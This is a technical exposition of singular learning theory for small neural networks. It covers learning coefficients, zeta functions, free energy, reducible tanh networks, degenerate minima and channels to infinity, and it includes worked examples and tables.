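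*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls 2λ the effective parameter count. By this measure, a tanh neuron fitting the zero function has one effective parameter instead of two. The paper also defines λ at a finite tolerance ε as the slope of log V against log ε. For the cross, this slope is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶, so it approaches ½ slowly as ε shrinks.

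### The same answer from the zeta function

Computing volumes directly gets difficult with more weights. Watanabe's theory instead uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where w stands for all the weights and φ is the prior. The integral converges when z is positive. A formula for it then extends to negative z, except at certain points, called poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is at −λ, and its order is m.

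For K = a²b² on the square, leaving out the constant prior density, the integral splits into two equal factors:

ζ(z) = (∫ |a|^(2z) da)(∫ |b|^(2z) db) = (2/(2z + 1))² = 1/(z + ½)²

This has a double pole at z = −½, so λ = ½ and m = 2 as before. For the bowl on the unit disc, polar coordinates give π/(z + 1), which has a single pole at z = −1.

The poles give the volume law because ζ(z) is also the integral over ε of ε^z dV/dε. If V = ε^λ for ε up to 1, that integral is λ/(z + λ), which has a single pole at z = −λ. Multiplying V by log(1/ε) raises the order of the pole by one.

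Any product of powers works the same way. Suppose K equals u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) in some coordinates u, and the volume element contains a factor |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|. Each coordinate u_j with a nonzero k_j contributes a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it.

### When the loss is not a product of powers

Most losses don't have this form, and even the bowl a² + b² is a sum. Resolution of singularities changes the coordinates so that the loss becomes a product.

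For the bowl, substitute a = u and b = uv in the part of the plane where |b| is at most |a|. The new coordinate v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point, so the substitution replaces the single point at the origin with a whole line of directions. The loss becomes

a² + b² = u²(1 + v²)

The factor 1 + v² stays between 1 and 2, so it affects only the constant c. The remaining factor is u², so k = 1. The substitution also changes the area element da db to |u| du dv, which shrinks near the origin, so h = 1. The rule then gives the expected value, λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The same calculation with a and b swapped covers the rest of the plane.

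More complicated losses need several substitutions and several overlapping sets of coordinates, and λ is the smallest value found in any of them. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that finitely many substitutions are always enough if the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Different choices of substitutions give the same λ and m.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* works through K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network. A neuron with activation z + z² and an added linear term cx has this loss up to constants, because its output is (ab + c)x + ab²x². Four sets of coordinates give m = 1 and λ = ¾, half the 3/2 that three parameters would normally give.

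Two rules from Watanabe's review give a shortcut. Learning coefficients add when a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, and the smallest one is the coefficient of the whole loss when it is a product of factors in separate weights. Replacing the coordinate c with c′ = ab + c doesn't change volumes and turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes ½. The second contributes ¼, the smaller of the coefficients of a² (½) and b⁴ (¼).

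### Learning coefficients of particular neurons

The table applies these methods to one-neuron networks, assuming that the inputs vary enough to determine the function. N is the number of inputs and d the number of weights, including biases.

| Network and target | d/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, one input, nonzero target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, one input, zero target | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| tanh, N ≥ 2 inputs, zero target | (N + 1)/2 | ½ | 1 |
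| tanh with bias, one input, constant target 0.5 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid with input and output biases, one input, constant target | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU, one input, nonzero target | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| ReLU with bias, N inputs, active neuron as target | (N + 2)/2 | (N + 1)/2 | 1 |
| ReLU off on all inputs, zero target | d/2 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron can compute all of the targets. *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) gives general formulas that reproduce the values of λ in the top two rows. The formulas also cover networks with more neurons, the subject of the next section.

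With N inputs, the loss for the zero target behaves like a²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The factor a² gives a pole at −½ and ‖w‖² gives one at −N/2, so λ is ½ for any number of inputs. Watanabe and Amari found this result in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*. With 100 inputs, the neuron has 101 weights but only one effective parameter.

On the part of the zero-loss set where a = 0 and w is nonzero, all 100 input weights are free. On the part where w = 0 and a is nonzero, only a is free, and the loss curves upward in all 100 input-weight directions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) defines a local learning coefficient by restricting the volume to a small neighborhood of one minimum. This coefficient is ½ on the first part and 50 on the second. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local one, because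 the slowest-shrinking region eventually contains nearly all the volume. For the same reason, enlarging the neighborhood can never raise the local coefficient, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes.

This saving depends on how the weights express the function. Watanabe and Amari point out that a linear neuron, a(w·x), computes the same functions as ordinary regression with the N coefficients aw. Regression has λ = N/2 for every target, while the neuron has λ = ½ at zero. A uniform prior over a and w is concentrated near the zero function. With one input, the product aw has a density proportional to log(1/|aw|), which is infinite at zero. The low complexity of the zero function can therefore also be described as a strong prior preference for it.

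For a ReLU neuron, the rescaling symmetry removes one weight from the count, so λ is (d − 1)/2 instead of d/2. In the earlier example with target f₀(x) = x, the loss is 1.25(ab − 1)², and the weights with loss below the tolerance ε form a strip around the hyperbola ab = 1 with a width proportional to √ε. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) handles ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the input space into regions according to which neurons are on. The network is linear within each region, so known results for linear networks apply there.

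Unlike sharpness, the local learning coefficient λ does not depend on the scale of the weights. In the ReLU valley, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvatures there differ fiftyfold. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates never changes λ, because near any point such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants.

If a ReLU neuron is off on all the data and the target is zero, V approaches a positive constant instead of zero, so λ is 0. Aoyagi removes such neurons from the network before the calculation.

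### Why half the Hessian rank is not enough

At many points the learning coefficient λ equals half the rank of the Hessian. On an arm of the tanh cross, for example, the rank is 1 and λ is ½. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet introduces the coefficient with the example of a loss that is a sum of eight squares in ten variables near a minimum, where the coefficient is 8/2.

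Using half the rank as a shortcut for λ fails at the crossing, where the rank is 0 but λ is ½, because the fourth-order term a²b² limits the volume. More generally, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, half the rank equals λ when the loss is locally a sum of squares, but the two can differ when the loss is quartic in some direction or its zero-loss set crosses itself. Half the rank is still a lower bound on λ.

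The sigmoid network with two biases has the same problem where its two surfaces of constant functions meet. The rank there is 1, so the estimate is ½, but λ is 1. Elsewhere on both surfaces, the rank is 2 and the estimate is correct.

### The free energy

The volume law determines how the marginal likelihood depends on the number of examples. Apart from a factor for the best achievable fit, the average behavior of the marginal likelihood follows the integral of exp(−nK) over the prior. Weights with K well below 1/n count almost fully, and weights with K far above 1/n count for almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly a constant times V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion of the free energy:

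F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

Here w₀ is any setting in the zero-loss set, so the leading term is n times the minimum loss, measured on the training data. The remainder Rₙ varies randomly with the data but does not grow with n. Aoyagi's 2008 paper outlines the proof, which uses the poles of the zeta function to find how fast V grows with ε, uses that rate to find the integral of exp(−nK), and then bounds the effect of replacing the average loss with the random training loss.

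For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the penalty is the one in BIC. With n = 1000, log n is 6.91 and log log n is 1.93. The two cases of the tanh neuron are then:

- nonzero target (λ = 1, m = 1): 6.9
- zero target (λ = ½, m = 2): 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.5

BIC gives the same penalty, 6.9, for the bowl a² + b² and the cross a²b². With a uniform prior on the square and the training loss replaced by its average, the exact penalties are 7.1 for the bowl and 2.1 for the cross, so the marginal likelihood is about 160 times higher for the cross. Part of this difference depends on the constants that the expansion leaves out.

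The sign flip lowers the free energy much less than a flat direction does. If the prior gives equal density to (a, b) and (−a, −b), the two minima of the one-neuron target contribute equally to the marginal likelihood. Counting both instead of one doubles the integral and lowers the free energy by log 2, or 0.69, for every n. A flat direction that lowers λ by ½ lowers the free energy by ½ log n, which is 3.5 at a thousand examples and 6.9 at a million. But if the analysis allows only positive b and rescales the prior to integrate to 1, the remaining density doubles and the free energy is the same as when both minima are counted.

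### Trading fit against complexity

The expansion also applies to separate regions of weights, each with its own minimum loss and learning coefficient. Their relative posterior probabilities depend on the difference in free energy. Lau and colleagues describe how the region around a flatter minimum can have a higher posterior probability despite a higher loss.

The ReLU neuron a·max(0, bx), which has no bias, shows the trade-off between loss and complexity in a single posterior. Let the inputs be 1 and 2, equally often, let the target be f₀(x) = 0.1x, and let the prior on (a, b) be uniform on the square [−1, 1]². If b is negative, the neuron predicts zero for both inputs, so the excess loss is 0.0125 throughout that half of the square and λ is 0. If b is positive, the excess loss is 1.25(ab − 0.1)². The neuron fits perfectly along the curve ab = 0.1, and λ is ½.

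Up to constants, the penalty in the expansion is 0.0125n for the neuron that is off and ½ log n for the one that fits perfectly. The two are equal at about n = 215. For smaller samples, the neuron that is off has the lower penalty, although it fits worse. The following probabilities come from integrating exp(−nK) over each half of the square, which includes the constants but ignores the randomness of the training data.

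| Examples n | Posterior probability that the neuron is off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 500 | 2% |

The probability rises at first because most functions in the active half fit much worse than the zero function. Their slopes range from −1 to 1, while the true slope is 0.1. A few examples are enough to count against most of them, but distinguishing a slope of 0.1 from zero takes far more. The actual crossover is at about 145 examples instead of 215, a shift of about a third due to the neglected constants.

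More generally, suppose one region has an excess loss higher by ΔK and a learning coefficient lower by Δλ. The crossover is near the n at which nΔK = Δλ log n. Since n grows faster than log n, the region with the better fit is always preferred once n is large enough. If the two regions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is preferred, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

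Murfet tells Filan that the posterior moves in a series of jumps to more complex and more accurate solutions as data accumulate. He warns that the theory alone does not show that these jumps happen in real systems, because unknown lower-order terms could hide them. In the ReLU example, the change is gradual. The probability that the neuron is off falls from 59% at 100 examples to 2% at 500.

Comparing free energies may not select the better-fitting model if the target gets weaker as the sample grows. Watanabe and Amari consider a true function so close to zero that predicting zero has an excess loss of only c/n per sample. Over n samples this adds up to c, however large n is, while the penalty for including the neuron keeps growing. The probability of selecting the model y = 0 therefore approaches 1 as n grows, even though the true function is not zero.

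"Simpler" in all these comparisons means easier to reach with a particular set of weights. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and the excess loss rises as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. At w = 1 it computes the identity, and λ is ½. The lookup table therefore counts as simpler, even though it takes far longer to describe. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity are closer in real neural networks, but leave the question open.

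### What the theory assumes

The expansion requires the excess loss to be analytic in the weights and the weights to lie in a bounded region. Tanh and sigmoid neurons meet the analyticity condition if the inputs are bounded, but ReLU neurons do not. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* dismisses this exception as unimportant, but it matters for a single neuron. An analytic excess loss that is zero throughout a small region must be zero everywhere, so λ = 0 would be impossible for any model whose loss depends on its weights. The ReLU neuron that is off has λ = 0 because its excess loss is not analytic.

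*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* also requires the average log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any nearby weights to be at least a constant multiple of the average of its square. This condition holds if the network can compute the true function or the target is regular, but can fail otherwise. It still holds for a tanh neuron with bounded, symmetric inputs and the target x². The best fit there is zero and both averages behave like a²b², so λ is again ½.

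Finally, the prior must be positive on the zero-loss set. Aoyagi proves that a prior has no effect on λ if it stays between two positive constants near those weights. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, violates this condition because it is zero at every degenerate point. Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. For the tanh neuron with one input, Jeffreys' prior behaves like |a||b|³ near the origin. The rule for products of powers then uses h = 1 for a and h = 3 for b, which gives ratios of 1 and 2. The learning coefficient for the zero target is the smaller ratio, 1, the same as for a regular model with two parameters.

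## What further hidden neurons add

For a single tanh neuron, the learning coefficient λ falls below its regular value only if the best fit is the zero function. With more neurons, minima are also degenerate for nonzero targets, because a neuron that the target doesn't need can switch off or copy another one. A network with H hidden tanh neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x)

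Unless a paragraph mentions biases or several inputs, there are no biases and one input, which varies over an interval around zero.

### Copies from flips and swaps

Each of the H hidden neurons keeps its own sign flip, so there are 2^H ways to choose the signs. Swapping two neurons only reorders the sum, so there are also H! ways to order them, which is called permutation symmetry. Together, these symmetries give 2^H H! weight settings that compute the same function: 2 for one neuron, 8 for two, 48 for three and about 3.7 billion for ten.

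Like the single flip, these symmetries create copies of a minimum without making it flatter. If the prior is the same around every copy, counting all 3.7 billion instead of one lowers the free energy by log(2¹⁰ · 10!), or 22.0, regardless of the number of examples.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, cite a 1993 proof by An Mei Chen and colleagues that if an analytic map of a tanh network's weights leaves the network's function unchanged whatever the weights are, the map is a combination of flips and swaps. Any other change of weights that preserves the function must therefore depend on the weights having particular values.

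### Sussmann's theorem and reducible networks

Sussmann's 1992 theorem identifies those weights. A network is reducible if a network with fewer hidden neurons can compute the same function. Without biases, this happens exactly when

- some output weight aᵢ is zero,
- some input weight bᵢ is zero, or
- two input weights are equal or opposite, bᵢ = ±bⱼ.

In the first two cases, the neuron outputs nothing and can be removed. In the third, one neuron with output weight aᵢ ± aⱼ replaces the pair. If none of these conditions holds, the network is irreducible, and the 2^H H! copies are the only weights that compute its function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates the theorem for networks with biases. In these networks, two neurons duplicate each other only if their biases match too, and a neuron with zero input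 weight outputs a constant that the output bias can absorb.

Without biases, an irreducible function determines its weights, because we can recover them one neuron at a time. We can flip signs so that every b is positive. For complex x, tanh(bx) becomes infinite at x = iπ/(2b) and at no point closer to zero. The neuron with the largest b therefore becomes infinite closest to zero, at a point where every other neuron is finite and can't cancel it. The position of that point gives b, and the rate at which f grows near it gives a. We can then subtract this neuron and repeat the argument to recover the others.

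The Fisher matrix has no inverse at any reducible setting, which is the converse of Fukumizu's result on irreducible networks. So if the target needs fewer neurons than the network has, every perfect solution is degenerate.

### Two neurons and a one-neuron target

Take the one-neuron target 2 tanh(x/2) again, and fit it with two neurons. The perfect solutions include three lines in the four-dimensional weight space.

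| | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 has no output weight | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | any |
| Neuron 2 has no input weight | 2 | 0.5 | any | 0 |
| The neurons share the work | any | 0.5 | 2 − a₁ | 0.5 |

Flips and swaps turn these into twelve lines, four of each kind, and Sussmann's theorem rules out any other solution. The line where a₂ is zero meets the line where neuron 2 has no input weight at b₂ = 0. At b₂ = 0.5 it meets the sharing line, and at b₂ = −0.5 it meets the flipped sharing line, on which the two input weights are equal in size and opposite in sign.

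These junctions connect all twelve lines. With one neuron, the solutions (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) were separate, and every path between them had to cross a barrier. A second neuron removes the barrier:

| Step | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move the output weight to neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reverse the input weight of neuron 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
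| Move the output weight back | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network computes 2 tanh(x/2) at every point on this path, so the excess loss K stays at zero. At the end of the path, both of neuron 1's weights have flipped sign.

The lines differ in how quickly the loss rises around them. At a typical point where neuron 2 is off, the loss curves upward in three of the four directions. Each contributes ½ to the local learning coefficient λ, so λ = 3/2. Where both neurons contribute to the output and b₁ = b₂ = 0.5, the loss curves upward in only two directions. A third direction runs along the line and adds nothing to λ. The fourth moves b₁ and b₂ apart while keeping their average, weighted by a₁ and a₂, at 0.5. This leaves the function unchanged to first order, so the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance and the direction contributes ¼. Therefore λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

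The smaller value determines λ for the whole model, so λ is 5/4, compared with 2 for a regular model with four weights. A general theorem that Aoyagi proved in 2008 for networks with one input gives the same value. With enough data, the posterior therefore puts more probability on two neurons that duplicate each other than on a pair in which one works and the other is off. This advantage grows only like n^¼, up to a logarithmic factor, so constant factors could outweigh it in samples of ordinary size.

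### Connected solutions in larger networks

The path above is an instance of a general result. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a tanh network is reducible, the weight settings that compute its function form a connected set, in which a path of finitely many straight segments joins any two points. If the network is irreducible, the weight settings that compute its function are isolated points.

The proof uses a spare neuron as temporary storage. It first merges duplicate neurons and switches off unneeded ones until at least one neuron has all its weights at zero. It then moves neuron i into the spare along three straight segments. The first copies neuron i's input weight and bias to the spare, the second shifts the output weight across, and the third sets neuron i's remaining weights to zero. Three such moves swap two neurons, and two moves flip one neuron if one of the moves reverses the sign.

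The number of segments can grow when few neurons are spare, but seven are always enough if at most half the neurons are necessary, because many neurons can then move at once.

The same reduction can test whether two networks compute the same function. We remove every redundancy from each network, make the remaining input weights positive, sort the neurons, and compare the results. For example, the two-neuron settings (2, 0.5, 0, 7) and (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), in the order of the tables above, both reduce to one neuron with weights (2, 0.5). Earlier procedures only flipped signs and sorted neurons, so they could give different results for two reducible networks with the same function.

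This theorem covers only paths on which the function stays exactly the same. Researchers have also found low-loss paths between separately trained networks, but the functions along those paths differ from one another, so Farrugia-Roberts is cautious about using the theorem to explain them. The set of reducible weights also has zero volume, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on whether training ends near it.

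### How a smaller network's minimum becomes a line

So far the extra neuron has been unnecessary. It also produces lines of constant loss when the smaller network fits badly and a better solution exists elsewhere. K is constant but above zero along these lines, so they are not flat directions in the sense used above.

Fukumizu and Amari start from a minimum of a smaller network and split one of its neurons. They replace a neuron with output weight a and input weight b by two neurons with weights (ra, b) and ((1 − r)a, b), where r is any real number. The network computes the same function for every r. The slope of the loss with respect to each new output weight equals the old slope with respect to a, and the slopes with respect to the two new input weights are r and 1 − r times the old slope with respect to b. Both old slopes are zero at the minimum, so the new slopes are zero too, and the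 single minimum becomes a line of critical points.

To find out which of these points are minima, move the two input weights apart:

b₁ = b + (1 − r)δ  and  b₂ = b − rδ

The first-order changes in the output cancel. The second-order change is ½r(1 − r)aδ²x² tanh″(bx), where tanh″ is the second derivative of tanh. Multiplying it by the error of the smaller network and averaging gives the change in the loss:

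ΔL ≈ ½ r(1 − r) A δ²,  where A = a E[(f(x) − y) x² tanh″(bx)]

The sign of A therefore determines which points on the line are minima and which are saddles. If A is positive, separating the neurons raises the loss for r between 0 and 1, and the points there are local minima. The rest of the line consists of saddles. If A is negative, the minima lie at r < 0 and r > 1, where the two output weights have opposite signs, and the saddles lie between them. Fukumizu and Amari's proof requires the smaller network's minimum to have a positive definite Hessian.

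With several inputs, A becomes a symmetric matrix with one row per input, plus one for any bias. The rule above holds if all of A's eigenvalues have the same sign. If some are positive and some negative, every point on the line is a saddle, because some way of separating the neurons always lowers the loss.

With one input and no biases, A is a single number, so part of the line consists of local minima unless A is zero. Fukumizu and Amari tested this with two logistic neurons and the target 2σ(x) − σ(4x), where σ is the logistic curve. Two neurons can match this target exactly. They generated 100 examples with slight noise and found the best fit of a single neuron, which had output weight 0.984 and input weight 0.475. Their version of A was 1.910. They then split the neuron into equal halves and evaluated the loss at a million random nearby points, and it was higher at all of them. The two-neuron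 network thus has a local minimum at which it computes only a one-neuron function.

Moving along the line turns this minimum into a saddle without changing the function the network computes, so that function alone doesn't determine whether a point is a local minimum. These lines also slow training, which a later section covers.

If the smaller network fits the target perfectly, its average error is zero at every input, so A is zero for the expected loss. The second-order term then vanishes along the whole line, and the loss rises as a fourth power, as in the previous example.

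A larger network can also contain the smaller one with an extra neuron whose input and output weights are both zero. That point is critical too, but Fukumizu and Amari prove that it is a saddle. Changing the extra neuron's input weight doesn't change the loss, but it makes the slope of the loss with respect to the output weight nonzero, so there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close by.

### How often training stops on these lines

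In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues measured how often training ends at a local minimum of this kind. They trained networks of one to five neurons on a function of two inputs, from many random starting points. They used the full dataset and a solver that followed the exact path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the starting weights were the only source of randomness.

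Without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended with duplicated neurons on a segment of minima. Networks of different sizes often reached exactly the same loss because they had learned the same function. When Martinelli and colleagues added biases, almost no runs ended on such a segment. This fits the condition on A, because a bias adds a row to the matrix and one more eigenvalue then has to have the same sign as the others.

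These minima are even rarer in networks with several outputs. Fukumizu and Amari left that case open, but according to later theoretical work cited by Martinelli and colleagues, such minima are extremely unlikely because they require a second matrix to be exactly zero.

### Channels to infinity

Training can leave the saddles on a line of split neurons, but when Martinelli and colleagues started training close to such a line, some runs entered a long channel parallel to it. In the channel, one neuron's output weight grows towards plus infinity and another's falls towards minus infinity, while their input weights approach each other. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

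To see what the pair computes, write its input weights as b + h and b − h, and its output weights as c/2 + q/(2h) and c/2 − q/(2h). As h shrinks with b, c and q fixed, the sum of the two output weights stays at c while their difference grows like 1/h. The large opposite weights turn the small difference between the two curves into a derivative:

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) → c tanh(bx) + q x sech²(bx)

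With several inputs, the last term becomes (v·x) sech²(w·x) for some vector v. This is a gated linear unit: the linear function v·x multiplied by a gate that depends on w·x. For tanh, the gate is 1 where w·x is zero and falls towards 0 on either side. For softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), the gate is the logistic curve, as in gated units that engineers deliberately build into networks.

With b = 1, c = 0 and q = 1, the pair quickly approaches its limit, x sech²(x), which equals 0.41997 at x = 1.

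| h | Output weights | Output at x = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | 0.4430 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | ±5 | 0.4210 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | ±50 | 0.4200 | 0.00001 |

Two tanh neurons with finite weights cannot compute x sech²(x) exactly. When this function is the target, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but has no minimum. Watanabe's theory as described so far does not cover this case, because it assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region.

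The error in the function shrinks like h². In general the loss approaches its limit at the same rate, and its slope along the channel falls like h³. The loss gets steeper across the channel, with its largest curvature growing like 1/h². Martinelli and colleagues confirmed the rates for the loss and the curvature on a network with 8 inputs and 8 softplus neurons, by repeatedly halving h and then letting training settle.

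The channels are not confined to specially chosen starting points. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from ordinary random initialisations, with biases, on a range of smooth and rough target functions. They counted a run as being in a channel if

- the weights had grown past a norm of 1,000,
- the input weights of at least two neurons pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine distance below 0.001), and
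- more than 90% of the remaining movement was along the channel.

They report a substantial share of such runs on every type of target, and a larger share on rougher targets. The training losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. Some channels involved three or more neurons, and in networks with several hidden layers they appeared in every layer.

In one small example, the best solution overall was at the end of a channel. The target was the sum of two steep S-curves, one shifted left and the other right. The network had two neurons without biases, so they couldn't shift their curves, but a single S-curve plus its derivative term fit the target closely.

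The evidence that the minima lie at infinity is mostly numerical. The solver never stopped inside a channel, but 1/h never exceeded a few hundred in a reasonable amount of computing time, except when Martinelli and colleagues forced h down. For the small example, they calculated the loss analytically and confirmed that it has stable minima at h = 0, but they have no general proof. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η stops much earlier, when the largest curvature reaches 2/η, and even a small penalty on large weights keeps them finite. It is easy to mistake the end of such a run for a flat minimum at finite weights.

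### The learning coefficient of H neurons

When the target is the zero function, no neurons are needed to fit it. The learning coefficient of H neurons in this case follows from the same kind of volume calculation that gave ½ for one neuron.

Expand each tanh as a power series, tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …. The network becomes

f(x) = S₁x − S₃x³/3 + 2S₅x⁵/15 − …,  where S_k = a₁b₁ᵏ + … + a_H b_Hᵏ

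The sums S₁, S₃, S₅ and so on are the odd moments of the weights. For small input weights, K is comparable to S₁² + S₃² + S₅² + …, so K is below the tolerance ε roughly when every odd moment is below t = √ε.

Now confine all H input weights to size s, and count the volume of weights that qualify.

1. The restriction leaves a fraction of about s^H of the volume.
2. The moment S_k is then at most of order sᵏ. If sᵏ is below t, that moment is small enough without further conditions.
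3. Each larger moment must cancel through the choice of output weights. S_k varies over a range of about sᵏ and must land within t of zero, which leaves a fraction t/sᵏ.
4. Cancelling the first i odd moments leaves tⁱ/s^(i²), since 1 + 3 + … + (2i − 1) = i².

The volume is therefore about tⁱ s^(H − i²). If H is larger than i², increasing s increases the volume, until s^(2i+1) = t and the next moment has to cancel as well. Once i² exceeds H, increasing s further loses volume. The best choice of i is thus the largest whole number whose square is at most H, which is √H rounded down. Putting s = t^(1/(2i+1)) into the volume gives ε^λ with

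λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)

| Neurons H | i | λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3/2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

When H is a perfect square, λ is √H/2. If we measure the number of effective parameters by 2λ, a hundred neurons have only ten, although they have 200 weights. For such H, the volume doesn't depend on s over a range of sizes, and adding up the contributions from all of these sizes produces a logarithm, so m = 2. The cross of the single neuron is the case H = 1.

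For two neurons and a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶, t = 0.001 and s = 0.1. Both input weights must be below about 0.1, which leaves 1% of the volume, and a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ must be below 0.001, which leaves about 1% of that. The remaining fraction is about 10⁻⁴, or ε^(2/3). If each neuron had to be switched off separately, the fraction would be only about ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The actual fraction is larger because two small nonzero outputs can cancel.

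The loss is unusually flat in this region. At a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, for example, moving the input weights to 2δ and −δ keeps S₁ at zero and leaves an output of about −2δ³x³, so the loss rises only as δ⁶. That direction contributes 1/6 to λ, and the direction that changes S₁ contributes 1/2, for a total of 2/3.

The count finds one large region, but a larger one could exist elsewhere, so the count proves only that λ is no higher than the formula. In work published in 2005, Aoyagi and Watanabe used resolution of singularities to settle the question for layered networks with one input. For one output and a zero target, the general theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper reduces to this formula.

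### A budget rule for other activations

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the calculation to other analytic activations. For one input, one output and a zero target, the bound comes from adding the powers in the activation's series, smallest first, until the total reaches H, the number of input weights. At most H powers are counted, and the last may be counted as a fraction to keep the total within H. The number of powers counted, including any fraction, is an upper bound on 2λ. The paper describes this as a shopping problem, with H as the budget and the powers as the prices.

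For tanh, the powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on. Two neurons give a total of 2 to allocate to these powers in order. The first power uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the second, so 2λ = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 and λ = 2/3 again. The swish activation, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. With two swish neurons, the remaining 1 covers half of the second power, so the total is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 and the bound on λ is ¾. Tanh has a lower value because it is odd, so the even moments never affect its output and the weights have fewer conditions to meet.

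With one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with the known values. With several inputs, there are more terms to count at each order, and the true λ can be lower than the bound, as it is for some linear networks. An earlier formula by Kurumadani did not apply where pieces of the zero-loss set cross, and for some networks it gave values far above the known ones.

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for wide networks that grows like H^(M/(M+1)) with M inputs, or √H with a single input. The parameter count grows in proportion to H, so the gap between it and λ widens as neurons are added. The bound does not establish whether trained networks come close to such values.

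### ReLU and polynomial networks

An extra ReLU neuron can add less to λ than an extra tanh neuron. Aoyagi proved in 2025 that λ for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons is a sum over groups of active neurons, where each group contributes the λ of a linear network of the same size.

Suppose a network has one output, and several of its ReLU neurons with biases are on for every input and together compute a nonzero linear function of the N inputs. These neurons contribute (N + 1)/2 to λ, however many there are, because the function has only N + 1 coefficients. A neuron that is off for every input contributes nothing. In the tanh example with a one-neuron target, adding a second neuron raised λ from 1 to 5/4, but adding a second ReLU neuron with a bias can leave λ unchanged, because that neuron is off throughout a whole region of its weights.

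With polynomial activations, λ stops growing at some width. The activation z + z², for example, contains only the powers 1 and 2. These add up to 3, so three neurons are enough to account for both, and Kurumadani's bound for the zero target is 1 for any width from three upwards. Without biases, such a network can compute only functions of the form px + qx², which have two coefficients. Kurumadani's result for polynomial activations applies only when the target needs no hidden neurons.

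If a polynomial model has two free weights, a computer can find λ exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. The paper's test cases include polynomial networks of increasing depth that reuse the same weights in several places.

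In tanh networks, the degenerate weights are exactly those whose function a smaller network can compute. The corresponding question for polynomial networks is whether every singular point of the set of computable functions, such as a tip or a crossing, is a function that a smaller network can compute. This was true in every case that mathematicians had fully worked out, but *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) shows that it is not always true.

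One of Graziani's examples has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of two neurons that square their input, and two outputs. The outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². The obvious solution squares x and y in the first layer, forms x² + y² and x² − y², and squares those. Another solution squares x + y and x − y in the first layer. Their squares combine to give x² + y² and 2xy, and the second output then follows from

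(x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)²

No swap or rescaling turns one solution into the other. (A third solution needs complex weights, which Graziani's theory allows.) Every neuron is active in each solution, no two neurons are duplicates, and no smaller network computes the same outputs. The set of computable functions has eight dimensions, but near this function it has separate sheets that cross.

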